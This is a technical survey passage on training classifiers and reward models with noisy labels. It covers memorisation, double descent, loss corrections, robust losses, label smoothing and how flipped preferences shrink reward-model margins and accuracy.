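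Mallinar and colleagues trained large residual networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted every label. More data did not remove the harm from flipped labels. In this and similar experiments, test error settled close to a straight line, rising by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. The figures from *DivideMix* follow almost the same line with ten classes.

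Nearest-neighbour classification, a simpler method, shows how such a line can arise. It gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it copies a wrong one about 20% of the time, however many images it has. A classifier that takes a vote among several neighbours can outvote the errors if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the training set, and its overfitting is then benign. Each label that a fully trained network memorises also seems to affect its predictions for similar images, although the network does not literally copy its nearest neighbour.

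Networks whose training is stopped early behave more like the voting classifier. When Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographed zeros from ones and stopped training at the best point, the error approached zero as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of flipped labels. The experiments also suggest that the theorem of Priebe and colleagues does not apply to a network trained until it fits every noisy label, because such a network does not meet the theorem's consistency condition.

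Mallinar and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted combinations of the training labels and resembles a very wide network. Suppose that the labels are numbers with random errors of variance σ², and that the method fits them exactly. If its eigenvalues, which measure how readily it learns finer and finer patterns, shrink in proportion to i^(−a), then

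squared error on noisy test labels → aσ².

σ² of this is unavoidable noise in the test labels, so memorisation adds (a − 1)σ². For kernels that correspond to standard wide networks, a is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data, so the added error is only σ²/d. A fixed penalty on complex solutions removes all of this added error. The effect on classifiers is much larger, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open why the slope is one.

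### Double descent

Memorisation requires a large enough network, but Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that using a smaller network reduces test error only over a limited range of sizes. They trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

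The peak came where the networks were only just able to fit all of their training labels. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε,

with ε set to 0.1 in practice (here ε is a tolerance for training error and not a flip rate). They expect trouble when the EMC is close to the actual number of training examples. A network of that size has essentially one way to fit all the labels, and squeezing in the wrong ones distorts its predictions everywhere. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find one that confines most of the damage to the mislabelled images.

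Training for longer also raises the EMC, so double descent can occur during training. With 20% noise, small networks improved throughout training, medium-sized ones improved and then got worse, and large ones improved, got worse and then improved again. With 10% noise, the second improvement sometimes took the error below its first minimum, and in those cases stopping early was not the best choice. In the *DivideMix* table, where the noise was heavier, accuracy at the end of training was still well below its peak.

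Label noise makes the peak higher and moves it towards larger networks, but networks trained on CIFAR-100 had a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the peak comes from a mismatch between the labels and what the network can easily represent. Wrong labels that followed a fixed rule too complicated for the network should therefore produce the same peak as random ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model and dates the first reports of it to about three decades before its rediscovery.

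Double descent probably matters little for most current systems. It usually disappears with early stopping, because the network never fits all of its labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it.

### Errors made by people and search engines

Most of these experiments used artificial noise, and small differences in how researchers generate it can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built datasets with natural errors at known rates. They collected 212,588 images, mostly by searching the web for the names of 100 object classes and 196 car models. Three to five people checked each image against its label, and they found about 67,000 mislabelled images. The researchers then used these to replace between 0% and 80%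 of the images in two clean datasets.

With random label noise, a photo of a dog might be labelled as a bus. Labelling errors in web data depend on the individual image. The mislabelled images look more like the class they are assigned to, and often show something that belongs to none of the dataset's classes. These differences could have opposite effects. Mislabelled images from outside the dataset did less harm in the dilution experiments, but images that closely resemble the wrong class may do more.

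Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, studied human labelling errors instead. They paid online workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 (three workers per image) and CIFAR-100 (one worker per image).

| Human labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17–18% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% |
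| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 narrow classes | 40.2% |

The 40.2% set for CIFAR-10 is deliberately noisier than the labels any group of workers produced. For most of the mislabelled images, at least one of the three workers had chosen the correct class, which helps explain why Zhu and colleagues could still train an accurate linear classifier on the set.

The workers' mistakes were not independent. If each worker had mislabelled a random 17.7% of images, at least two of the three would have been wrong on 8.3% of all images, so the majority label would have been wrong on at most 8.3%. It was wrong on 9.0%, so the errors must have been concentrated on certain images or classes. Wei and colleagues found that workers confused trucks and cars about 25–30% of the time and snakes and worms about 20% of the time, but rarely confused most other classes.

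In CIFAR-100, this concentration sometimes made one wrong label more common than the correct one, as with pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars. A classifier trained on these labels would tend to learn the wrong name even if it memorised nothing. Some CIFAR-100 images fit more than one class, so some of the disagreements were not mistakes.

Early stopping is also likely to be less effective against such errors. If labellers make the same mistake on many similar images, the network can learn the mistake as a shared pattern in the early phase. *DivideMix* describes a similar effect with artificial errors that swap similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The network was overfitting and overconfident within ten epochs. Wei and colleagues report that networks memorised human errors differently from artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes, and that methods designed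 to resist noise had more trouble with the human errors.

### Language models

Language models also learn the true pattern before they memorise the wrong labels, at least in arithmetic. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the true sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although the training data never contained those answers. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only later.

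By the end of training, the models reproduced almost every wrong answer they had seen and still solved almost every new addition problem correctly. By contrast, an image classifier that fits all of its labels typically has an error rate on new images close to the share of its training labels that are wrong. Wrong labels may do less harm in addition because an exact rule covers every problem, so a model can memorise a wrong answer to 3012 + 2473 without changing its answer to 3012 + 2474. There is no such rule for classifying photographs, and memorising the wrong label for one blurred cat can change the classifier's predictions for similar pictures.

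Ordinary text classification seems to fall between these cases. With 40% symmetric noise, the pretrained encoder that Khan and Misri fine-tuned was wrong on about 22% of test examples, well below the share of wrong labels, so it did not behave like an image classifier that had fully memorised its training labels. Pretraining may have helped, since the encoder could recognise similar messages before it saw any labels, but a short training run could have the same effect.

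Developers usually fine-tune language models for a few epochs, so training tends to stay in the early phase of learning. Memorisation should be most likely when they train a large model on a small dataset for many epochs.

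## Which losses limit the harm in classification?

Once a network trained with cross-entropy has begun to recognise cats, a mislabelled picture of a cat changes its weights more than a correctly labelled one does. Using a different loss changes this effect without altering the data or the architecture, so it is one of the easiest remedies to try. The two main approaches are to use known error rates to cancel the effect of wrong labels on average, and to limit how much any single label can change the weights. Both can work very well on artificial noise, but the gains are less consistent on real labelling errors, where the best-known robust loss sometimes does worse than cross-entropy.

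### Correcting the loss for two classes

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out the two-class correction in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Suppose labellers mark a share ρ₊ of the positive examples as negative and a share ρ₋ of the negative examples as positive. For a given prediction, let ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) be the ordinary loss with a positive and a negative label. The goal is a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Each class supplies one equation:

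(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(+) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+)

(1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(−) + ρ₋ ℓ̃(+) = ℓ(−)

Solving the pair gives

ℓ̃(+) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+) − ρ₊ ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(−) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(−) − ρ₋ ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

If a classifier gives an example a 90% chance of being positive, the cross-entropy is 0.105 for a positive label and 2.303 for a negative one. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. An example that really is positive carries a positive label 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the cross-entropy for the correct label.

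Knowing the rates also solves the problem of unequal errors. The smudged digit from earlier was more likely a "1" than a "7", but it got the label "1" only 44% of the time because labellers mistook 20% of 1s for 7s. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the classifier should answer "positive" whenever the probability of a positive label exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. With "1" as the positive class, ρ₊ is 20% and ρ₋ is 0, so the threshold is 40% and the classifier correctly answers "1". Developers can get the same result by weighting the two labels differently in training, here 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "7".

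### Variance and wrong error rates

The correction is right on average, but it makes chance fluctuations larger. Subtracting one corrected loss from the other gives

ℓ̃(−) − ℓ̃(+) = [ℓ(−) − ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

so a flipped label changes the corrected loss by more than it would change the ordinary one. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, the variance caused by the flips is 2.8 times as high as without the correction. With 40% flipped, it is 25 times as high, and averaging it away takes 25 times as much data. This is the same square law that governs how many noisy labels a classifier needs in the first place.

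Label noise does the most harm when the dataset is small. On Heart, a benchmark with 270 examples, the corrected logistic loss of Natarajan and colleagues reached 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. Always choosing the larger class would score 56%. On artificial data with two cleanly separated classes, the same loss still reached 98.5% with 40% flipped.

A developer may also get the rates wrong. If the true flip rate is ρ in both classes and the developer assumes r, the average corrected loss becomes

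[(1 − ρ − r) ℓ(correct) + (ρ − r) ℓ(wrong)] / (1 − 2r).

If the estimated noise rate is too low, the correction leaves some noise behind. Assuming 20% when the truth is 40% has the same average effect as training without a correction on 33% flips. If the estimate is too high, the wrong label gets a negative weight. Cross-entropy for that label has no upper limit, so the model can keep lowering its loss by making its predictions more extreme. In both cases the correct label keeps the larger weight as long as the true and estimated rates are below 50%, so accuracy can hold up even when the model's confidence becomes unreliable. This may be why Natarajan and colleagues found accuracy mostly close to its usual level when they misstated the rates by up to 0.4.

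### Correcting the loss for many classes

With more than two classes, the error rates form a transition matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of class i receives label j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proposed two ways to use this matrix.

The backward correction generalises the two-class formula. It multiplies the list of losses for every possible label by the inverse matrix T⁻¹. Averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the list by T, which cancels T⁻¹.

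The forward correction changes the prediction instead. It multiplies the network's class probabilities p by the error rates to predict the noisy label, and then applies cross-entropy:

forward loss for label i = −log Σ_j T_ji p_j.

In the example above, the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Loss when the classifier gives "positive" 90% | Positive label | Negative label |
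|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Backward correction | −0.627 | 3.035 |
| Forward correction | 0.301 | 1.347 |

The same predictions minimize the forward loss and the clean loss, although the two losses have different average values. With unlimited data, the best prediction of the noisy labels is the true class probabilities multiplied by T, and if T is invertible, only the true probabilities produce it. The forward loss is never negative, and at these error rates it never exceeds 1.61.

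The backward loss has no lower limit, which is dangerous in a network that can memorise its training labels. As the network becomes certain of an example's given label, right or wrong, the loss on that example falls towards minus infinity. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies these negative values as a cause of overfitting and proposes a version of the loss that cannot go below zero.

The forward correction does not rule out memorisation either. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) shows that if each label comes most often from examples of its own class, a network can minimise the forward loss on its training set by predicting every noisy label with certainty. The correction's guarantee applies to the average loss over unlimited data, not to the finite sample that a network can memorise.

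Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on residual networks. In CIFAR-10 they flipped 60% of the labels in five classes, such as from truck to automobile. In CIFAR-100 they changed 60% of the labels in every class to that of a similar class. They ran each experiment once.

| Accuracy with 60% flips | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, T known | 74.3% | 36.8% |
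| Forward, T known | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Forward, T estimated | 77.6% | 15.9% |
| Cross-entropy, no added noise | 90.1% | 68.5% |

Forward correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when it was given the true matrix of label-flip probabilities, even though most labels in the affected classes were wrong. That matrix contains the information needed to undo the flips, but it is not supplied with real labels.

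To estimate T, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an image that the network assigns to it with very high probability, treat it as a perfect example of the class, and take the error rates from the network's output for that image. They suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for this to work well. A more basic problem is that at a 60% flip rate, if most beavers are labeled "dolphin", the images with the highest probability of that label are beavers, so the method treats a beaver as a perfect example of a dolphin.

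Forward correction can do worse than no correction if its noise matrix is poorly estimated. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu measured 58.7% accuracy for plain cross-entropy, 39.2% for forward correction with an estimated matrix and 63.2% with the true matrix.

The corrections helped little with natural label errors. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels in 14 classes, plus 50,000 training images with clean labels. Patrini and colleagues estimated T by comparing clean and noisy labels for the same images, which should be more accurate than estimating it from a network. A 50-layer network trained on the million noisy images reached 68.9% accuracy with cross-entropy, 69.1% with the backward correction and 69.8% with the forward correction. The same network reached 75.2% when trained only on the 50,000 clean images, and 80.4% when trained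 first on the noisy set with the forward loss and then on the clean set. Changing the loss therefore raised accuracy by less than a point, while adding clean labels after forward-corrected training raised it by more than ten. Using a single matrix also assumes that every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, which is probably false for photographs of clothes.

### Losses that need no error rates

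Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that tolerate noise without any knowledge of its rate. Their condition is that the losses for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the network predicts:

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C.

They call such a loss symmetric. The proof that it tolerates symmetric noise takes three lines. If an example's true label is y and the noise rate is η, its expected loss is

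(1 − η) L(y) + [η/(K − 1)] × (sum of the losses for the wrong labels)

= (1 − η) L(y) + [η/(K − 1)] × [C − L(y)]

= ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] × L(y).

The first term is constant, and the bracket in front of L(y) is positive whenever η < (K − 1)/K. The noisy loss therefore increases with the clean loss, and the same classifier minimises both.

Mean absolute error meets the condition. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, giving 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. Since the probabilities sum to one, the losses for all K labels sum to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition, because with two classes its losses sum to 1.39 when the network predicts 50–50 and to 4.62 when it predicts 99–1. Wrong labels therefore penalise confident predictions under cross-entropy,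 but add the same amount whatever the network predicts under absolute error.

For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues also assume that some classifier reaches zero loss on clean data and that, in every class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to preference training.

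In practice, absolute error's advantage over cross-entropy comes from its gradient. The theorem for symmetric losses doesn't explain the advantage on its own, since Priebe and colleagues proved that some networks tolerate just as much symmetric noise without a special loss. The symmetric-loss theorem applies to any fixed set of models, including ones too simple to represent the true probabilities. But it concerns the expected loss, and a network that memorises every noisy label brings its training loss to zero under absolute error too.

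Absolute error also harms calibration. Its expected value is linear in the predicted probabilities, so the best prediction is 100% for the most common label, even if that label leads by only 55% to 45%. A network that fully minimised it would give no useful information about its uncertainty.

### How the gradient treats a suspicious label

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a loss between the two, generalized cross-entropy:

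loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy becomes cross-entropy as its parameter q approaches 0. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the label, and this is absolute error up to a factor of two. The gradient with respect to p has size 1/p for cross-entropy, p^(q−1) for generalized cross-entropy and 1 for absolute error in the form 1 − p. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.7, these sizes are 10, about 2 and 1.

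Training adjusts p through the network's scores, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Multiplying each figure by p(1 − p) gives the gradient with respect to the labelled class's score.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

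Under cross-entropy, the least plausible labels pull hardest, while under the other two losses, labels of moderate probability pull hardest and very implausible ones have almost no pull. In the earlier example with 40% noise, a mislabelled cat pulled with a strength of 0.96 and a correctly labelled one with 0.4. With generalized cross-entropy, the strengths are 0.10 and 0.28, so a correct label pulls nearly three times as hard as a wrong one.

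Absolute error gives little weight to any label that the network assigns a low probability, which includes correct labels on difficult examples as well as wrong labels. At the start of training on CIFAR-100, the network gives every label a probability of about 1%, so the gradient from absolute error is about a hundredth of the gradient from cross-entropy on every image. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a residual network on the clean CIFAR-100 labels with each loss. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after 7 epochs, while absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs.

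### The first results

On easier tasks, absolute error limited the harm from label noise, as theory predicted. With 60% symmetric noise on MNIST, Ghosh and colleagues measured 98.0% accuracy with absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On news stories with 50 topics, absolute error was four points less accurate than cross-entropy with clean labels but seven points more accurate with 60% noise.

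Zhang and Sabuncu compared all the main approaches on CIFAR, taking each network at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% |
| Absolute error | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| Generalized, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% |
| Forward, T known | 85.1% | 54.7% | 88.1% |

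Generalized cross-entropy beat even forward correction with the true noise matrix under symmetric noise, but it did worse than plain cross-entropy when the errors swapped similar classes. If 40% of cats are labeled "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a substantial probability for every cat. The loss discounts labels that the network gives a low probability, so it does little to reduce the effect of these errors.

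These scores date from 2017 and 2018. Most later losses are designed to keep the robustness of absolute error without its slow early learning. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes two common methods. One divides a loss by its sum over all labels, which makes it symmetric. The other mixes a robust loss with one that trains the model faster, such as cross-entropy.

### Label smoothing

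Label smoothing changes the target and keeps cross-entropy. Instead of asking for 100% on the labelled class, it takes away a share s and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

loss = −(1 − s) log p(label) − (s/K) Σ log p(k).

With s = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 91% for the labelled class and 1% for each of the others. If the network assigns a wrong label a probability of 4%, smoothing reduces the gradient on that label's logit only from 0.96 to 0.87 in magnitude, so the wrong label has almost as much influence at first. Smoothing helps mainly because this gradient reaches zero when the label's probability reaches 91%, which limits how confidently the network can memorise the label.

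The formula is the same, up to a constant factor, as the average loss in the dilution experiment on MNIST. On average, smoothing by s acts like replacing a share s of the labels at random, but without the chance variation that made random labels harmful. The backward correction for symmetric noise does the reverse by subtracting a multiple of the losses for the other labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) lists both smoothing and a negative version of it among current methods.

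### Do robust losses still beat cross-entropy?

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* has the fairest recent comparison, because it tunes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. It also introduces α-MAE, which combines absolute error with a symmetric version of cross-entropy, made by subtracting cross-entropy's average over all labels. The gradient of this symmetric version with respect to the labelled class's score is the same at every probability, so learning does not stall on difficult examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

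| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| Absolute error | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Generalized | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| α-MAE | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 42.0% |

The best robust losses easily outperform cross-entropy under symmetric noise. But cross-entropy outperformed all nine alternatives in the comparison when the labels were clean or had heavy class-conditional noise.

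The second of those results depends on the learning-rate schedule. These networks used one that lowers the rate gradually. When the researchers instead held the rate constant and cut it tenfold for the last 5% of training, accuracy under 40% class-conditional noise rose from 42.0% to 65.0% with α-MAE, but only from 45.5% to 49.1% with cross-entropy. The change took cross-entropy from slightly better than α-MAE to 16 points worse. The researchers also tuned the weight decay only at 80% symmetric noise, so cross-entropy might do better at lower noise levels with settings chosen for them.

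The advantage probably also depends partly on when training stops. Zhang and Sabuncu evaluated each network at its best epoch, and generalized cross-entropy led by 5 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. In the 2026 comparison, where networks trained for a fixed 120 epochs, α-MAE led by 18 points. The networks and losses differ, so the two leads are not strictly comparable, but a robust loss should help most when training runs too long. Early stopping does not close the gap everywhere, since generalized cross-entropy still led by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100.

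Robust losses do not fully prevent memorisation either. Hu and Ma tracked the accuracy of networks trained with generalized cross-entropy and a newer combined loss on CIFAR-100, with artificial and human label errors. Accuracy rose quickly, but in several settings it then levelled off or fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels.

Evidence on natural label errors is mixed. On 50 classes of WebVision, a set of images collected from the web, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* reports 61.2% for cross-entropy, 59.4% for generalized cross-entropy and 74.0% for SGCE, its own symmetric version of generalized cross-entropy. SGCE also used an extra normalisation step on the network's scores, so the loss may not account for all of its lead of nearly 13 points over cross-entropy. Three other recent losses scored between 67% and 69%.

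Models trained with the six robust losses in the same study scored between 77% and 81% on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels from human workers were wrong. The study doesn't report a cross-entropy result for those labels. The linear classifier on pretrained features described earlier scored about 96% with human labels that had the same error rate, so a good pretrained model can matter far more than the choice of loss.

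In text classification, too, the gain from changing the loss can be small. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) filters out examples with suspicious labels and has GPT-4o relabel them, though GPT-4o gets some of the new labels wrong. Training on the relabelled examples with reversed cross-entropy, which is equivalent to absolute error, raised accuracy by one to two points over ordinary cross-entropy in all 16 settings tested.

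Rankings of methods can also change when each is tuned separately. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) studied 13 methods for learning from several unreliable labellers per example. On one set of news articles, the method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the one that had ranked ninth came first. That tuning used clean validation labels, which developers often lack, but across 35 datasets they found that noisy labels from the same labellers could also identify good settings. A developer can therefore tune both a robust loss and cross-entropy on the data at hand and compare them before deciding whether to switch.

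## How much do flipped preferences degrade a reward model?

Random flips shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores far more than they change which response scores higher. When 30% of the preference labels are wrong, reward models usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy, and occasionally more than ten, but the average gap between scores can fall by half or more. Much of this shrinkage follows from the Bradley–Terry formula and would occur even with unlimited data.

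### What flips do to the best-fitting model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. Like any logistic regression, it tries to match the probabilities in its training labels. Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B with probability p, and random errors then reverse a share ε of all labels. The label now favours A with probability

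p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If the model gives A a margin of m over B, its average loss on this pair is −p′ log σ(m) − (1 − p′) log σ(−m). The slope of this loss is σ(m) − p′, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = p′, or

m = log[p′/(1 − p′)].

With p = 0.9 and no flips, the best margin is log 9, or 2.20. With 30% flips, p′ is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and the best margin drops to log(0.66/0.34), which by coincidence is also 0.66. The table shows the best margin for three pairs.

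| Labellers who prefer A | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Every margin stays positive, so A still scores higher than B, as the 50% threshold for two classes implies.

Large margins shrink the most. No margin can exceed log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 0.85 at 30% flips, because even a response that every labeller prefers gets the wrong label 30% of the time. Very small margins halve at 25% flips, and larger ones halve at lower flip rates. The 90% pair's margin halves at 18.75% flips, which lower p′ to 75% and the margin from log 9 to log 3.

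The formula is exact for a single pair, but a reward model has to give each response one score, and the shrunken margins do not always add up. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of 90%, then A leads C by 4.39 without flips. With 30% flips, the two steps shrink to 0.66 each and add up to 1.33, but the labels that compare A directly with C imply a lead of only 0.82, so no set of scores can match all three comparisons exactly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the correct model for uniform random flips is the Copas likelihood, which builds the flip rate into the predicted probability, much as the forward correction does for classifiers.

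The flips discussed so far come on top of labellers' ordinary uncertainty about similar responses, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with only this uncertainty, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The results still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, although the researchers suspect that the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

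### When smaller margins become wrong rankings

Flips might do little harm if they only shrank the margins. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that some uses of a reward model, such as picking the highest-scoring of several responses, depend only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning the size of the margins also matters, but halving all of them has the same effect as doubling β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A developer who knew about the shrinkage could lower β to compensate, but no single value of β would fully undo it, because flips shrink large margins more than small ones.

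When data are limited, flips also make the ranking less accurate. A reward model estimates each margin with some error, and flips reduce the margin without reducing the error. Suppose this error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without flips, the model ranks the 90% pair correctly almost every time and the 60% pair 79% of the time. With 30% flips, the 90% pair loses 70% of its margin, but the model still ranks it correctly 91% of the time. Accuracy on the 60% pair falls to 63%.

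Collecting more pairs reduces the estimation error. By the square law from classification, a dataset with 30% of its preferences flipped would need about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many pairs to match the precision of clean labels.

### Accuracy with 25% to 50% noise

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows what share of its best accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

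| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are highly robust to noise, but these percentages make the losses look small because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. A reward model with 70% accuracy before any labels are flipped would keep 71% of it even if flipping reduced the model to guessing. If that model keeps 95.4% of its accuracy, it falls to 67% and loses about a sixth of its lead over guessing; if it keeps 78.9%, it falls to 55% and loses about three-quarters of that lead.

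One of the two largest models degraded the most, on HH-RLHF. Llama 2 Chat degraded much less on the same data, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it had probably already learned some of the preferences that the flipped labels obscured.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests two kinds of noise on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" (−3) to "significantly better" (+3). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 8,700 training pairs, using a loss with learned boundaries between the levels. In some runs they replaced labels with random levels, and in others they moved labels up or down by one level.

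| Labels changed | Replaced at random: RewardBench | Replaced at random: RM-Bench | Moved one level: RewardBench | Moved one level: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

Moving every label by one level did almost no harm, because such a move can change how strong a preference is but never reverses it. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

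Replacing 50% of the labels at random reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties, because three of the seven levels favour one response, three favour the other and one is a tie. RewardBench accuracy still fell by 8.6 points. The paper describes performance with 25% of the labels replaced as matching the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Differences of this size may be partly chance, since moving all the labels by one level gave a better RewardBench score than moving 75% of them.

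Replacing half of the labels lowered reward-model accuracy by nine points on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons but by only two on its safety comparisons. This is consistent with noise first making the model misrank closely matched responses, though the categories also differ in subject matter.

Flipped labels also hurt ordinary Bradley–Terry models more on some unfamiliar tasks than on data like their training set. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 25% of the labels flipped in training sets drawn from Unified-Feedback, a mixture of preference data. With 40,000 training pairs, the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B fell from 74.5% to 71.2% on held-out pairs from the same mixture, but from 75.7% to 67.5% on RewardBench. About two-thirds of the RewardBench drop came from its reasoning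 category, where accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, close to guessing. With 400,000 training pairs, RewardBench accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

A developer who had checked only held-out pairs from the same source would have missed most of the damage in the smaller run.

### Margins, changed rankings and response length

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured margins as well as accuracy. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models for one epoch each. One used DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. The results are averages over five training runs for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. The table shows DeBERTa's results on 8,552 unchanged test pairs.

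| Labels reversed | Drop in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 0.15 |

According to a curve Wu fitted, the average margin halved at 16.3% flipped preferences for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. At 30% flips, DeBERTa had therefore lost well over half of its margin but only about a quarter of its accuracy advantage over random guessing.

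The two halving points lie on either side of the Bradley–Terry formula's prediction. A well-calibrated model with DeBERTa's accuracy of about 67% would have mostly small margins, which should halve when roughly 20–25% of labels are flipped. Under the formula, a margin that halves at 16.3% must start at about 2.7, or 94% confidence. DeBERTa was therefore probably overconfident when trained on the original labels.

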